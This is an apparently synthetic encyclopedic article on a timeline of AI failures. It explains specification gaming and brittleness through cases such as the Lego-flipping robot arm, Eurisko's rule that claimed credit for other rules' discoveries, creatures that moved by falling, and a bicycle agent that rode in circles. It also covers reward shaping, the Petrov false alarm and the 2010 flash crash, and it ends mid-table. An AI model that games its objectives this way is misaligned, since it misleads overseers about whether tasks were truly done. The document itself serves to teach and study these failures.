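# A timeline of AI failures, and what the cases show about specification gaming and brittleness

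## What counts as an AI failure, and the 2016 timeline

An AI failure is a case in which an artificial intelligence system does something other than what its makers or users wanted. The term covers events as different as a simulated robot exploiting a flaw in its training program, a photo app mislabelling a face and a car driving into a lorry. Since 2016 researchers have collected such cases in lists and databases, partly to warn engineers and partly to argue about what more capable systems might do. Two patterns recur in these collections. One is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the measure its designers gave it without doing the task they intended. The other is brittleness, in which a system that works in testing fails when conditions change.

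Many AI failures harm nobody. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda for the field, covers only *accidents*, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Incident databases are similarly limited to *incidents*, events in which a deployed system caused harm or nearly did. A program that cheats at a video game in a laboratory is neither an accident nor an incident by these definitions, but it is still a failure. Such cases are often more instructive, because the researchers know exactly what they rewarded.

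### Objectives, proxies and gaming

A machine learning system finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so its designers have to define success as a number, called the *objective*. Training increases this number if it is a score, reward or fitness measure, and decreases it if it is an error measure, as in many systems. It does this by changing the system's internal settings a little at a time and keeping the changes that improve the objective. The designers' intentions affect this process only if they are written into the objective.

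*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, uses the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a reasonable time with nothing broken. The *design specification* is the formula the designer writes, which rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The *revealed specification* is what the robot actually does, which may match neither the formula nor what the designer wanted.

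The formula is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what we want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing a set of tests stands in for working code. A proxy is harmless as long as the only way to raise it is to do the job, but it causes problems when there is an easier way and the system learns it during training.

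This problem is usually called *specification gaming*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, give the standard definition in *Specification gaming* (2020), which is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their example, a simulated robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm learned by *reinforcement learning*, which means trying actions and repeating those that earn reward, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and was easier than picking the block up and placing it on the blue one. The learning algorithm worked correctly, and the mistake was in the reward the designers had specified.

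Whether a surprising solution is gaming therefore depends on what people wanted, and can't be judged from the score alone. Experts were also surprised when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, but nobody complained, because the goal was to win. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped block on one spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell the good end from the bad. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a working test for AI models: an action counts as gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it, while an unintended action with a low score is only an error.

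*Reward hacking* is specification gaming by a system that learned from rewards. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that some researchers use the term only for exploits that happen during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including by a finished model in use. The broad sense is more useful for language models, because behavior they learn in training persists in work where they receive no reward.

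### One robot, three causes of failure

Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problems they describe with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. With a small addition, the example can illustrate all three main causes of failure.

An AI system can fail because its objective is wrong. If the owners reward the office robot for an office free of messes, but measure this by what the robot can see, it can earn the reward by disabling its own vision or covering the mess with something opaque. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from machine learning researchers, gives a domestic version in which a robot that has to minimise visible clutter could push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. The collection also distinguishes flawed rewards from loosely constrained environments, where a system does something that its designers had thought impossible and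 so never forbade. The office robot would be doing this if it got through a door that everyone believed it could not open and left the rubbish in the neighbours' office.

A system can also fail when its objective is right but its input is unfamiliar. Methods the robot learned in an office, for example, can be dangerous on a factory floor. Amodei and colleagues call this *distributional shift*, and they worry especially that the robot will make bad decisions without any sign that something is wrong. *Brittleness* is the resulting weakness, a sharp loss of performance when inputs or conditions differ from those of training and testing. The difference can be much smaller than that between an office and a factory. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, lists tilted, zoomed and noisy images among the inputs that can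 make a system fail, and it has a separate entry for incomplete testing under realistic conditions.

The last cause is an *attack*, which the original robot story leaves out. The robot has a sound objective and works in its usual office, but a thief sticks a printed pattern on a laptop so that the robot's camera classifies it as rubbish, and then collects the laptop from the bins. Siva Kumar and colleagues divide all failures into intentional ones, which involve an adversary, and unintentional ones, which don't. Seven of the eleven kinds of intentional failure in their table involve no unauthorised access. The attacker uses the system as any customer could, but with an input chosen to mislead it.

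Specification gaming and brittleness need different fixes. A better reward won't help a robot that fails in a factory because it was never trained in one, and more training data from factories won't stop the robot from covering up messes if it is rewarded for not seeing any.

### The list of October 2016

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity: a Timeline of AI Failures* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) is one of the earliest attempts to list such cases by date. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and an early advocate of AI safety research. His co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker", is listed with a Microsoft affiliation but looks like a joke about the company's spelling checker, since the acknowledgements refer to a single author.

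He gathered examples wherever he could find them, including from his Facebook and Twitter contacts, whom he thanks. Of the sixteen entries, twelve cite news or magazine articles, two cite Wikipedia, one cites a Google blog and one cites a research paper. At least one citation is wrong. The entry on the 2010 market crash cites an article about software that predicts crime, which is also the source for the entry on recidivism.

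Three rules governed the selection. An entry had to be a failure of the intelligence that the system was meant to have, and not an ordinary bug. Only the first occurrence of each kind of failure went in. Hacking and other intentional causes stayed out. In shortened wording, this is the result:

| Year | Failure | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | The General Problem Solver could not solve real-world problems | Wikipedia |
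| 1982 | Eurisko, a program for making discoveries, discovered how to cheat | Magazine feature |
| 1983 | A warning system reported a nuclear attack that was not happening | Wikipedia |
| 2010 | Trading software caused a stock market crash | News (wrong article) |
| 2011 | An assistant, told "call me an ambulance", began calling the user Ambulance | Magazine |
| 2013 | Image classifiers saw objects in pictures of noise | Research paper |
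| 2015 | An automatic email responder wrote unsuitable replies | Company blog |
| 2015 | A factory robot grabbed and killed a man | News |
| 2015 | Image tagging software labelled Black people as gorillas | News |
| 2015 | A content filter let adult material through | News |
| 2016 | Software for predicting reoffending gave racist results | News |
| 2016 | Computer-game characters designed unauthorised superweapons | News |
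| 2016 | A patrol robot collided with a child | News |
| 2016 | A champion-level Go program lost a game | News |
| 2016 | A self-driving car had a fatal accident | News |
| 2016 | Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, became abusive | News |

The timeline includes different kinds of events. The General Problem Solver had a limitation that researchers took years to appreciate, a factory robot killed someone, and a Go program lost one game of a match it won.

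Some entries also fit the rules poorly. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker exclude early deaths from industrial robots because the robots' intelligence played no part in them, and cite in a footnote Kenji Urada, a Japanese worker who died in 1981. It is then hard to see why the 2015 factory death qualifies, either as a failure of intelligence or as a first. Siva Kumar and colleagues class Tay as a *poisoning attack*, in which people corrupt a system by feeding it bad material to learn from. By that reading, the rule against hacking would exclude Tay from the list.

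Besides listing failures, the paper divides them into mistakes during learning and mistakes during performance. In a learning mistake, the system learns "a different, but correlated function" from the one its designers wanted. The examples are an image classifier that supposedly learned to recognise backgrounds instead of tanks, a simulated cyclist that rode in circles around its target, a program that paused a game to avoid losing, and soccer players that repeatedly touched the ball to earn credit for possession. The paper gives no separate examples of performance mistakes and only refers to several possible causes.

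This split by timing is a coarse guide to what went wrong, because it groups different problems together as learning mistakes. The tank classifier, if the story is true, had a reasonable objective but misleading photographs, so fixing it would take new data. The cyclist had a bad reward and needed a new objective. None of these four cases appears in the timeline itself, where only Eurisko is plainly specification gaming.

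The journal version, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018), has a more ambitious title and lists Yampolskiy as the only author. Its abstract keeps the argument and adds that the work is a "first attempt to assemble a public data set of AI failures". That claim is generous, because the 2016 text had pointed readers to a LessWrong forum page of examples of badly behaved AIs, although that page was not a dated list with stated rules.

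### The "exponential trend"

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker see an "exponential trend" in the timeline, so they expect failures to become more frequent and more serious as AI grows more capable.

Exponential growth means that the count multiplies by about the same factor in each equal period. The list has three entries for the half-century before 2010, with none between 1983 and 2010, then three for 2010 to 2014 and ten for 2015 and 2016, so the count stays nearly flat for decades and then jumps. Asking friends for examples in the autumn of 2016 would produce much the same pattern even if the true rate of failure had never changed, because people remember recent news and newspapers had only lately begun to treat AI as news. There were also far more AI systems in use by 2016 than in 1983. The list doesn't record how often AI systems were used, so failures per use could have fallen even as total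 failures rose.

The rule about first occurrences makes matters worse because the list includes each kind of failure only once, so a thousand more abusive chatbots would not change the count. At best, such a list can show only how fast new kinds of failure appear, but the prediction is about how frequent failures are. The list is no better evidence of how serious failures are, since its 1983 entry, a false alarm of nuclear attack, could have caused far greater losses than anything from 2016.

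Yampolskiy restated the argument on the website Mind Matters in *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020). By then the timeline had twenty entries. The additions were a story-writing program of 1977 that produced the wrong stories, a medical system of 2015 that rated patients with asthma as lower risk, a game-playing agent of 2016 that exploited its reward, and a beauty contest of 2016 in which an AI judge marked down dark-skinned contestants. He still called the trend exponential, and suggested that the timeline also reflected the "AI Winter", a period of low funding and interest. But none of the twenty entries is later than 2016. Nobody believes that AI systems then went three and a half years without failing in new ways, and the entries end there because the collecting stopped.

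The prediction may still be true. Databases that record repeated failures are better for testing it, though they also have reporting problems.

### "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X"

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's other generalisation is that an AI designed to do a task will eventually fail at it. They concede that this may seem trivial but recommend it as a tool for prediction. For example, they forecast that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny and that a Mars robot will misjudge the ground and fall into a crater.

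The claim that an AI system will eventually fail is weak because it covers both very reliable and very unreliable systems. If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For any p above zero, this approaches certainty as n grows. A system that fails once in ten uses has about a 65 per cent chance of failing within ten uses, and one that fails once in a million has about a 63 per cent chance of failing within a million. The claim is equally true of both, although the difference between them matters greatly to a buyer or a regulator. Because the claim includes no rate or date, no observation could count against it either, since a defender could always reply that a system with a clean record has not run for long enough.

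Strictly, the "eventually" in the slogan does not follow if people keep repairing the system. If engineers halve the yearly chance of failure every year, starting from 10 per cent, the chance of the system ever failing is at most 20 per cent (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on), so it would probably never fail. Few real systems improve so steadily, but whether one does is an engineering question.

One forecast, that software for screening job applicants would be systematically biased and so hire low performers, did come close. Rudner and Toner describe a tool with which Amazon rated résumés from one to five stars. It had learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired, and it marked down wording such as "women's chess club captain". The tool was biased, but it is unclear how much Amazon used it, so nobody can say whether it led to bad hires. The failure was predictable because the tool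 used resemblance to past recruits as a proxy. A person who knew this could have foreseen the direction of the bias, which the slogan does not indicate.

### Fewer failures, or none

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker use the timeline in a larger argument about security. They observe that a cybersecurity breach is usually unpleasant but tolerable. Someone loses money or privacy, occasionally a life, and the defenders get another chance, so the sensible aim is to reduce the number of successful attacks. They consider failures of *narrow AI*, meaning systems built for one kind of task, about as serious. But a single failure of the mechanism controlling a *superintelligent* system, one far more capable than people, might end in human extinction, so they argue that AI safety must aim for zero successful attacks. They also hold, under the name "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system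 eventually fails. Together the two claims imply that nobody can make a superintelligent system safe, and they accept this. They suggest that narrow AI could supply most of the benefits anyway, but they doubt that a ban on general AI would work.

The obvious reply is that failures vary in severity and people learn from the small ones. Aviation and medicine improved this way, and a timeline of past failures would have little point otherwise. Rudner and Toner give this reply some support. They judge that in simple, tightly limited uses, people will often notice specification problems quickly, and the rest are likely to do limited damage. Amodei and colleagues likewise thought that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, by focusing on problems they could already test on the systems of 2016.

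The paper addresses this point and accepts it for narrow AI. For superintelligence, it argues that "learning from failure is not an option" because there will be only one chance, and that success is a "binary option" because people either control the system or they do not. Ordinary testing fails for the same reason. A company can release unfinished software to volunteers and fix the problems they report, but nobody should try that with a program that might escape control on its first run.

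The answer would be sound if a failure really did remove the power to correct it. But between a chatbot and a superintelligence there may be many systems that can fail badly while still leaving people able to correct them, and people could learn from those failures. The paper itself calls it an open problem to tell narrow projects from ones that might become general, so it cannot identify the point at which people get only one chance. People learn only from failures they notice, though, and Rudner and Toner worry most about misspecifications too subtle to show up in tests, which come to light after long use or at large scale.

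The step from the timeline to superintelligence is also weaker than it looks. The argument is that a general AI will have all the failures of narrow systems, plus new ones, because it can do everything they do. But a system with more abilities need not repeat every old mistake. One that understands ordinary speech, for example, will not mistake "Ambulance" for its user's name. And even if a final failure either happens or doesn't, its probability can still be reduced. The paper concludes that the best anyone can hope for is a "probabilistically safe system". If so, work that lowers the chance of a final failure from one in ten to one in a thousand is very valuable, even though the chance never reaches zero.

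## 1959–1999: programs that exploited their own scoring rules

The oldest entry in the 2016 timeline is the General Problem Solver, and it involves no cheating. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the program in the late 1950s to work on any problem that a user could describe as a starting position, a goal and a set of permitted moves. It looked for a difference between its current position and the goal, then for a move that would reduce the difference. If that move was not yet possible, the program made enabling it a new goal. The method worked on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and on proofs in elementary logic.

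It did not work on real problems, because the number of possible sequences of moves grows too fast as solutions get longer. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 100,000 five-step sequences and 10^20 twenty-step sequences. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 3,200 years to check all the twenty-step ones. Good hints about which moves to try reduce the choices at each step, but the number of sequences still grows exponentially. With three plausible moves instead of ten, the same computer could check every twenty-step sequence in under four seconds, but forty-step sequences would take it almost 400 years.

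This failure was easy to see because the program didn't reach its goal. The programs that follow scored well, so their makers had to look closely to notice that something was wrong.

### Eurisko and the rule that claimed credit

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built Eurisko in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It was the successor to AM, a program that had rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers from basic set theory. Both programs used heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if a function is interesting, look at its extreme cases". Eurisko could also apply its heuristics to one another, so it could invent new rules as well as new concepts.

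Eurisko invented rules and needed a way to tell good ones from bad, so it stored a worth score of up to about 1,000 for every rule and concept, along with a list of the rules that had led to each. When a discovery proved valuable, the rules listed for it gained worth, and the program then favoured them when choosing what to do next.

Eurisko raised a rule's worth when the rule discovered a valuable concept. One of the first rules the program invented rose almost to the top of the scale. Lenat could not see why, so he watched it run. Whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, the new rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. It gained worth whenever any rule did well, so it could soon outrank the rules that made the discoveries.

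Lenat used the list of discoverers as a proxy for usefulness, and the rules could write to it. This was hard to prevent because the rules could also change any safeguard he put into the program. He eventually set aside a small core of code that no rule could alter. Another rule recommended deleting all machine-made rules as worthless. It was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to delete it early on.

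Lenat described both incidents in *EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983), a journal article written close to the events. The journalist George Johnson retold the first in 1984, in the feature that the 2016 timeline cites. Johnson got the story from Lenat, so the two accounts are not independent, and neither includes a log of the run. In Lenat's favour, he was reporting an embarrassing bug in his own program, long before anyone used it in arguments about AI safety. However, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984) that Lenat's written account of AM, his earlier program, did not match the program itself.

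The source code could help here, but for forty years nobody else had it. Lenat kept it private and later said he had no copy. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, notes that the code's status remained unknown until after his death in August 2023. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes how it was found that November. Lenat's thesis on AM had named the files needed to "steal" the program. A search for those names led to his old directories in an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, which had been password-protected during his lifetime. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on a modern computer.

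No one has yet confirmed the story from the code. White_Flame describes finding it and seveno4 explains how to start the program, but neither reports a run in which a rule took credit for other rules' work. Eurisko generated the rule while running, so the rule may be missing from the saved files even if Lenat's account is accurate. Lenat also worked on Eurisko at Xerox, and the version he had there is probably lost. People can still check whether rules were able to write to the list of discoverers and whether the program rewarded every name on it. If both are true, the trick was at least possible, and a few runs in which it didn't appear would be only weak evidence against the story.

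Eurisko's best-known success was winning the national championship of Traveller, a space combat game, two years in a row with fleets it designed. The organisers changed the rules before the second contest, but the new rules allowed a player to destroy its own ships, which let Eurisko keep much the same strategy. They then threatened to abolish the contest if it won again, and Lenat withdrew. Although the wins annoyed other people, they were legal and were what Lenat wanted, so they don't count as specification gaming. The rule that claimed credit does count, because Lenat wanted useful rules and this one scored highly without being useful.

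### Falling towers and a circuit that suited one chip

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, had similar trouble with simulated animals. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), he used artificial evolution to design bodies made of jointed blocks and the controllers that moved them. His program generated random creatures, scored each one, copied the best with random changes, and repeated this over many generations. It scored walking by speed over the ground, and some creatures evolved into tall, stiff towers that moved by falling over.

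A rigid tower 20 units tall that topples sideways moves its centre by 10 units. Over a ten-second trial, that gives an average speed of one unit per second without legs or coordination, and a taller tower would be faster. A creature with half-formed legs might shuffle only a fraction of that distance. Evolution keeps whatever scores best now, so it can discard the beginnings of legs long before they become useful.

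Sims solved this by making every creature fall before he measured its speed. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle power until the creature's centre had sunk as low as it would go. He also warned that evolving creatures would exploit any error in the simulated physics that gave them free energy. In his paper, he mentions the falling only as something he had to prevent. The more colourful details, such as towers that somersaulted, come from a later collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues.

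In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved circuits on a real chip that software could rewire. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit could use a hundred of the chip's cells but no clock, which engineers would normally use to time the waves. The cells react within billionths of a second, while one wave of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, so the circuit had to produce long delays from very fast parts. After a few thousand generations, one design could tell the tones apart almost perfectly.

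Thompson then held cells at a constant value to find out which mattered. Only about a third did. A few of these had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he froze them. They presumably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, which ordinary circuit design tries to exclude. The result was ingenious, but it depended on details that vary from chip to chip and even across one chip, so the circuit performed worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. It also worked reliably only within the temperature range of about ten degrees in which it had evolved.

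It is hard to call this cheating, because Thompson had deliberately lifted the usual design rules to see what evolution would do with the physics of the chip, and the circuit did the task he set. It would fall short only for a manufacturer, who needs a design to work on other chips from the production line. The experiment didn't test for that, since every trial used the same chip. Thompson's later work scored each circuit on several chips at different temperatures. This addresses brittleness by varying the test conditions while keeping the task the same, whereas Sims had to change what he measured.

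### The bicycle that rode in circles

Sims and Thompson scored whole designs, whereas a reinforcement learning system gets rewards while it acts, which gives designers another way to make mistakes. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent on a simulated bicycle, first to balance and then to ride to a goal as well.

The second task is hard to learn from a reward at the goal alone, because an agent moving at random almost never gets there to receive it. The usual remedy is *shaping*, adding smaller rewards for progress along the way. The idea comes from behavioural psychology, where a trainer rewards an animal for each partial step towards a trick.

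In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a reward whenever it got closer to the goal, with no penalty for heading the other way. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward encouraged this behaviour.

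In an invented example, the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, far from the goal. Each lap takes it about 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres further away. If the agent earns a point for each metre of approach and loses nothing for retreat, every lap earns about 60 points. A straight ride to a goal one kilometre away earns 1,000 points and then ends, while the circling agent passes 1,000 points on its seventeenth lap and can carry on. Circling also makes it easy to stay upright, because a steady curve is very stable on a bicycle.

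Yampolskiy and Spellchecker have the agent riding around the *target*. A bicycle that circles its target stays at the same distance from it, so it would earn nothing from this reward for getting closer. The story makes sense only if the agent circles somewhere else.

The football agent that kept touching the ball is a similar but less well documented case. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list it as a real event, while *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents it as a hypothetical. People usually trace it to a private communication from David Andre and Astro Teller, who evolved a team for the 1998 RoboCup contest in simulated football. Their paper *Evolving Team Darwin United* does not mention the story, and the scoring system it describes would make the trick nearly worthless.

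Andre and Teller could not score teams on goals alone, because a team of beginners hardly ever gets one. They also gave some credit for getting near the ball and for kicking it, but made each item count for more than all the lesser items together. Kicking was worth at most a hundredth of a point, and a goal was worth a whole point. A kick earned credit only if the player then saw the ball roll out of kicking range, so small repeated touches would not have counted. Once a team could score goals, the credit for kicking made practically no difference. Andre and Teller don't say whether they took these precautions because of something an earlier team had done.

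### A bonus that makes loops worthless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general repair. They traced well-known bugs in shaping to the form of the added reward, and worked out which form is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its normal reward plus a bonus:

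F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If γ is 1, there is no discounting and the bonus is the gain in potential. A move towards the goal then earns as much as the opposite move loses.

Klassen's slides contain a small example without discounting. A bicycle starts at the first of four places in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move costs 1 point, except for the final move into the goal, which earns 100. To encourage the bicycle, a designer could add 3 points for every forward move between places, and nothing for moves back or the final move into the goal. Alternatively, the designer could give the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. A forward move between places then adds 3 points, a move back takes 3 away, and the final move again adds nothing. A loop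 from the first place to the fourth and back takes six moves, which gain 3 points in total under the first scheme and lose 6 under the second.

| Reward | Move forward | Move back | Loop of six moves | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −6 | 97 |
| With 3 points for moving forward | +2 | −1 | +3 | 106 |
| With a difference in potential | +2 | −4 | −6 | 106 |

With the one-sided bonus, the agent gains 3 points on each loop. Riding another loop always scores higher than going to the goal now, so an agent that maximizes its score never finishes. With the potential, the agent loses 6 points on each loop, just as it did originally. Every route from the first place to the goal, including the straight ride, earns 9 points more than before, so the ranking of the routes stays the same.

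The γ in the formula is easy to overlook. Suppose γ is 0.9, place A has potential 0 and place B has potential 10. Going from A to B earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points, and going back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as −9 and the loop earns nothing. If the designer left γ out, the agent would gain 10 points and then lose 10 a step later, which would count as a loss of 9, so each loop would yield a net gain of one point, measured from its start. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement on this subject. Single moves within a loop can still earn a bonus under the safe formula, as the move from A to B does, but looping can't raise the total.

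The general proof works in the same way. Add up the discounted bonuses over T moves, and every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the agent carries on indefinitely and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to nothing. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and since every policy gets the same addition from a given start, the best one remains the best. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too, which is important because real training seldom finds the exact optimum.

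Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other form of bonus is safe in every environment. A designer who knows enough about a particular environment may still find another bonus that is safe there.

### What the repair leaves open

When an attempt can end, the proof requires the final potential Φ(s_T) to be zero, or the bonus would favour some endings over others. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows how this can reward a fatal step, using an agent that has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, so halfway there it is −0.5. Death ends the attempt, so the potential in the lava is zero, and stepping in from halfway earns an immediate bonus of 0.5. The best possible step towards the goal from the same distance earns about 0.12.

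The theorem still holds in this example. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or succeeds, so only the task's own reward separates the two outcomes, and the best policy still avoids the lava. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy easily, and early in training the immediate reward for dying is larger than the one for making progress.

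Even a well-behaved potential only gives the learner a hint. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that in the simplest kind of learner, which keeps a table of values for its states, adding the bonus is equivalent to using Φ as the starting guess for those values. If the guess were exactly right, there would be little left to learn. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that the benefit also depends on the agent's starting values and the task's rewards. A poor choice of potential can waste a designer's time, but it won't change which policy is best.

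A more serious limit is that the theorem preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. Suppose the designers of Klassen's bicycle had used the one-sided points as the whole reward, instead of adding them to a better one. A loop of six moves would earn 9 points, 3 for each of its three forward moves. Adding a difference in potential would not change that total, because the potentials cancel around the loop. The best policy would be to ride back and forth forever, and by the theorem it would remain the best after the addition.

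The same goes for the robot arm that flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it. If flipping is the best way to earn the task's own reward, it remains the best policy whatever potential the designers choose. To get the arm to stack the block, they have to notice the flipping and write a different reward.

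## 1983–2016: a false missile alarm, a market crash and the Tay chatbot

Eurisko, Sims's creatures and the circling bicycle gamed their objectives in research projects, where this mainly wasted the researchers' time. The 2016 timeline also lists systems that were already in use when they failed, including a Soviet satellite network, a program for selling futures and a Microsoft chatbot. The usual accounts of these three cases leave out details that bear on whether AI failed at all.

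### Sunlight on clouds

Ground radar can't see a missile until it rises above the horizon. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimate that Soviet radars could give at most 15 minutes' warning of an American attack. In 1983 the Soviet Union added satellites to its command system to extend the warning time to about 30 minutes. The satellites' infrared sensors monitored the American missile fields for the hot exhaust of a launch, and a computer determined whether a signal came from a missile. Officers in a bunker south of Moscow then had to validate the warning.

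Reflected sunlight also contains infrared, so to keep it from looking like a launch, the designers had the satellites view the missile fields at a grazing angle, almost along the earth's surface. Light from the ground then passed through a long stretch of air, which absorbed much of it.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was about 32,000 km up, watching Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Malmstrom lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but in this alignment they can act as mirrors. High clouds would also have had little air above them to absorb the light. The viewing angle that normally suppressed sunlight therefore made it much brighter. As different clouds caught the sun, the system reported one launch, then another, and eventually five.

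Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a guess, though the later repairs are consistent with it. The next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup, to provide a constant second view of the missile fields from an angle without the same reflections. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* treats reflected sunlight as the established cause, and says the software was rewritten to filter it out better.

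*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, saw a wall panel reading "LAUNCH" and a computer rating of "high reliability". But he had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and he knew that the system had flaws. He judged the alarm false and told his commanders so.

Petrov later said that the lack of radar confirmation had influenced him too, but it can't have been strong evidence at the time. He decided in less than five minutes, according to a note added to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), a reprint of the earlier article. By the estimates above, the radars could not have seen real missiles for roughly another ten minutes. The small number of launches was stronger evidence of a false alarm. The repeated warnings added little support for an attack because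 they all came from one satellite facing the same glare.

The Soviet authorities published no findings, and the incident stayed secret until the early 1990s. They investigated Petrov's conduct, and he believed the investigators wanted to blame him for faults in the equipment.

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, co-wrote the 2000 article, which called the incident "all but disastrous", but he gave Korducki a calmer assessment. The alert went automatically to several higher command centres, and Petrov could neither order nor stop a launch. Even if the leadership had believed the warning, it would first have issued a preliminary command that only made a launch order possible, and it would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig is describing the procedure, and frightened leaders might not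 have followed it. He still thinks Petrov's decision took courage.

The warning program applied criteria that engineers had written and, as far as anyone has reported, learned nothing from data. The false alarm still belongs in this timeline of failures in the intelligence a system was meant to have, because the program's job was to interpret signals. It is also a good example of brittleness, since the design worked until the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up in a way its makers had not allowed for.

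The 1983 alarm does not meet the rule that admits only the first failure of each kind. Russia Matters mentions an American early-warning radar that mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile in 1960. If the Soviet system counts as AI, the American radar seems to count too.

### A program that sold faster as trading grew

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker describe the 2010 event as a "trillion dollar flash crash" caused by complex AI trading software. On the afternoon of 6 May, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It recovered nearly all of this in the next fifteen minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016).

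Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash. Their staffs released the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* in September 2010, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary. The main events took place in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

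Investors were already nervous about European debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55 per cent since the early morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale, the same group had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

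The 9 per cent limit was meant to protect the market. According to a statement quoted by Benefits Canada, traders normally treat high volume as a reasonable proxy for liquidity, which is how easily someone can sell without moving the price. Selling a small share of the volume in a busy market should therefore do little harm. But volume also counts trades between traders who want to get rid of the contracts immediately.

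A simplified example shows how the program could speed itself up. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute whatever happens, so the program starts by selling 900. If the buyers keep these contracts, total volume rises to 10,900 and the program sells 981 in the next minute. Its rate soon settles at about 989. Now suppose that short-term traders pass each contract along, so that it changes hands five or twelve times within the minute, counting the program's own sale:

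| Minute | Program sells, 5 changes of hands | Total volume | Program sells, 12 changes of hands | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
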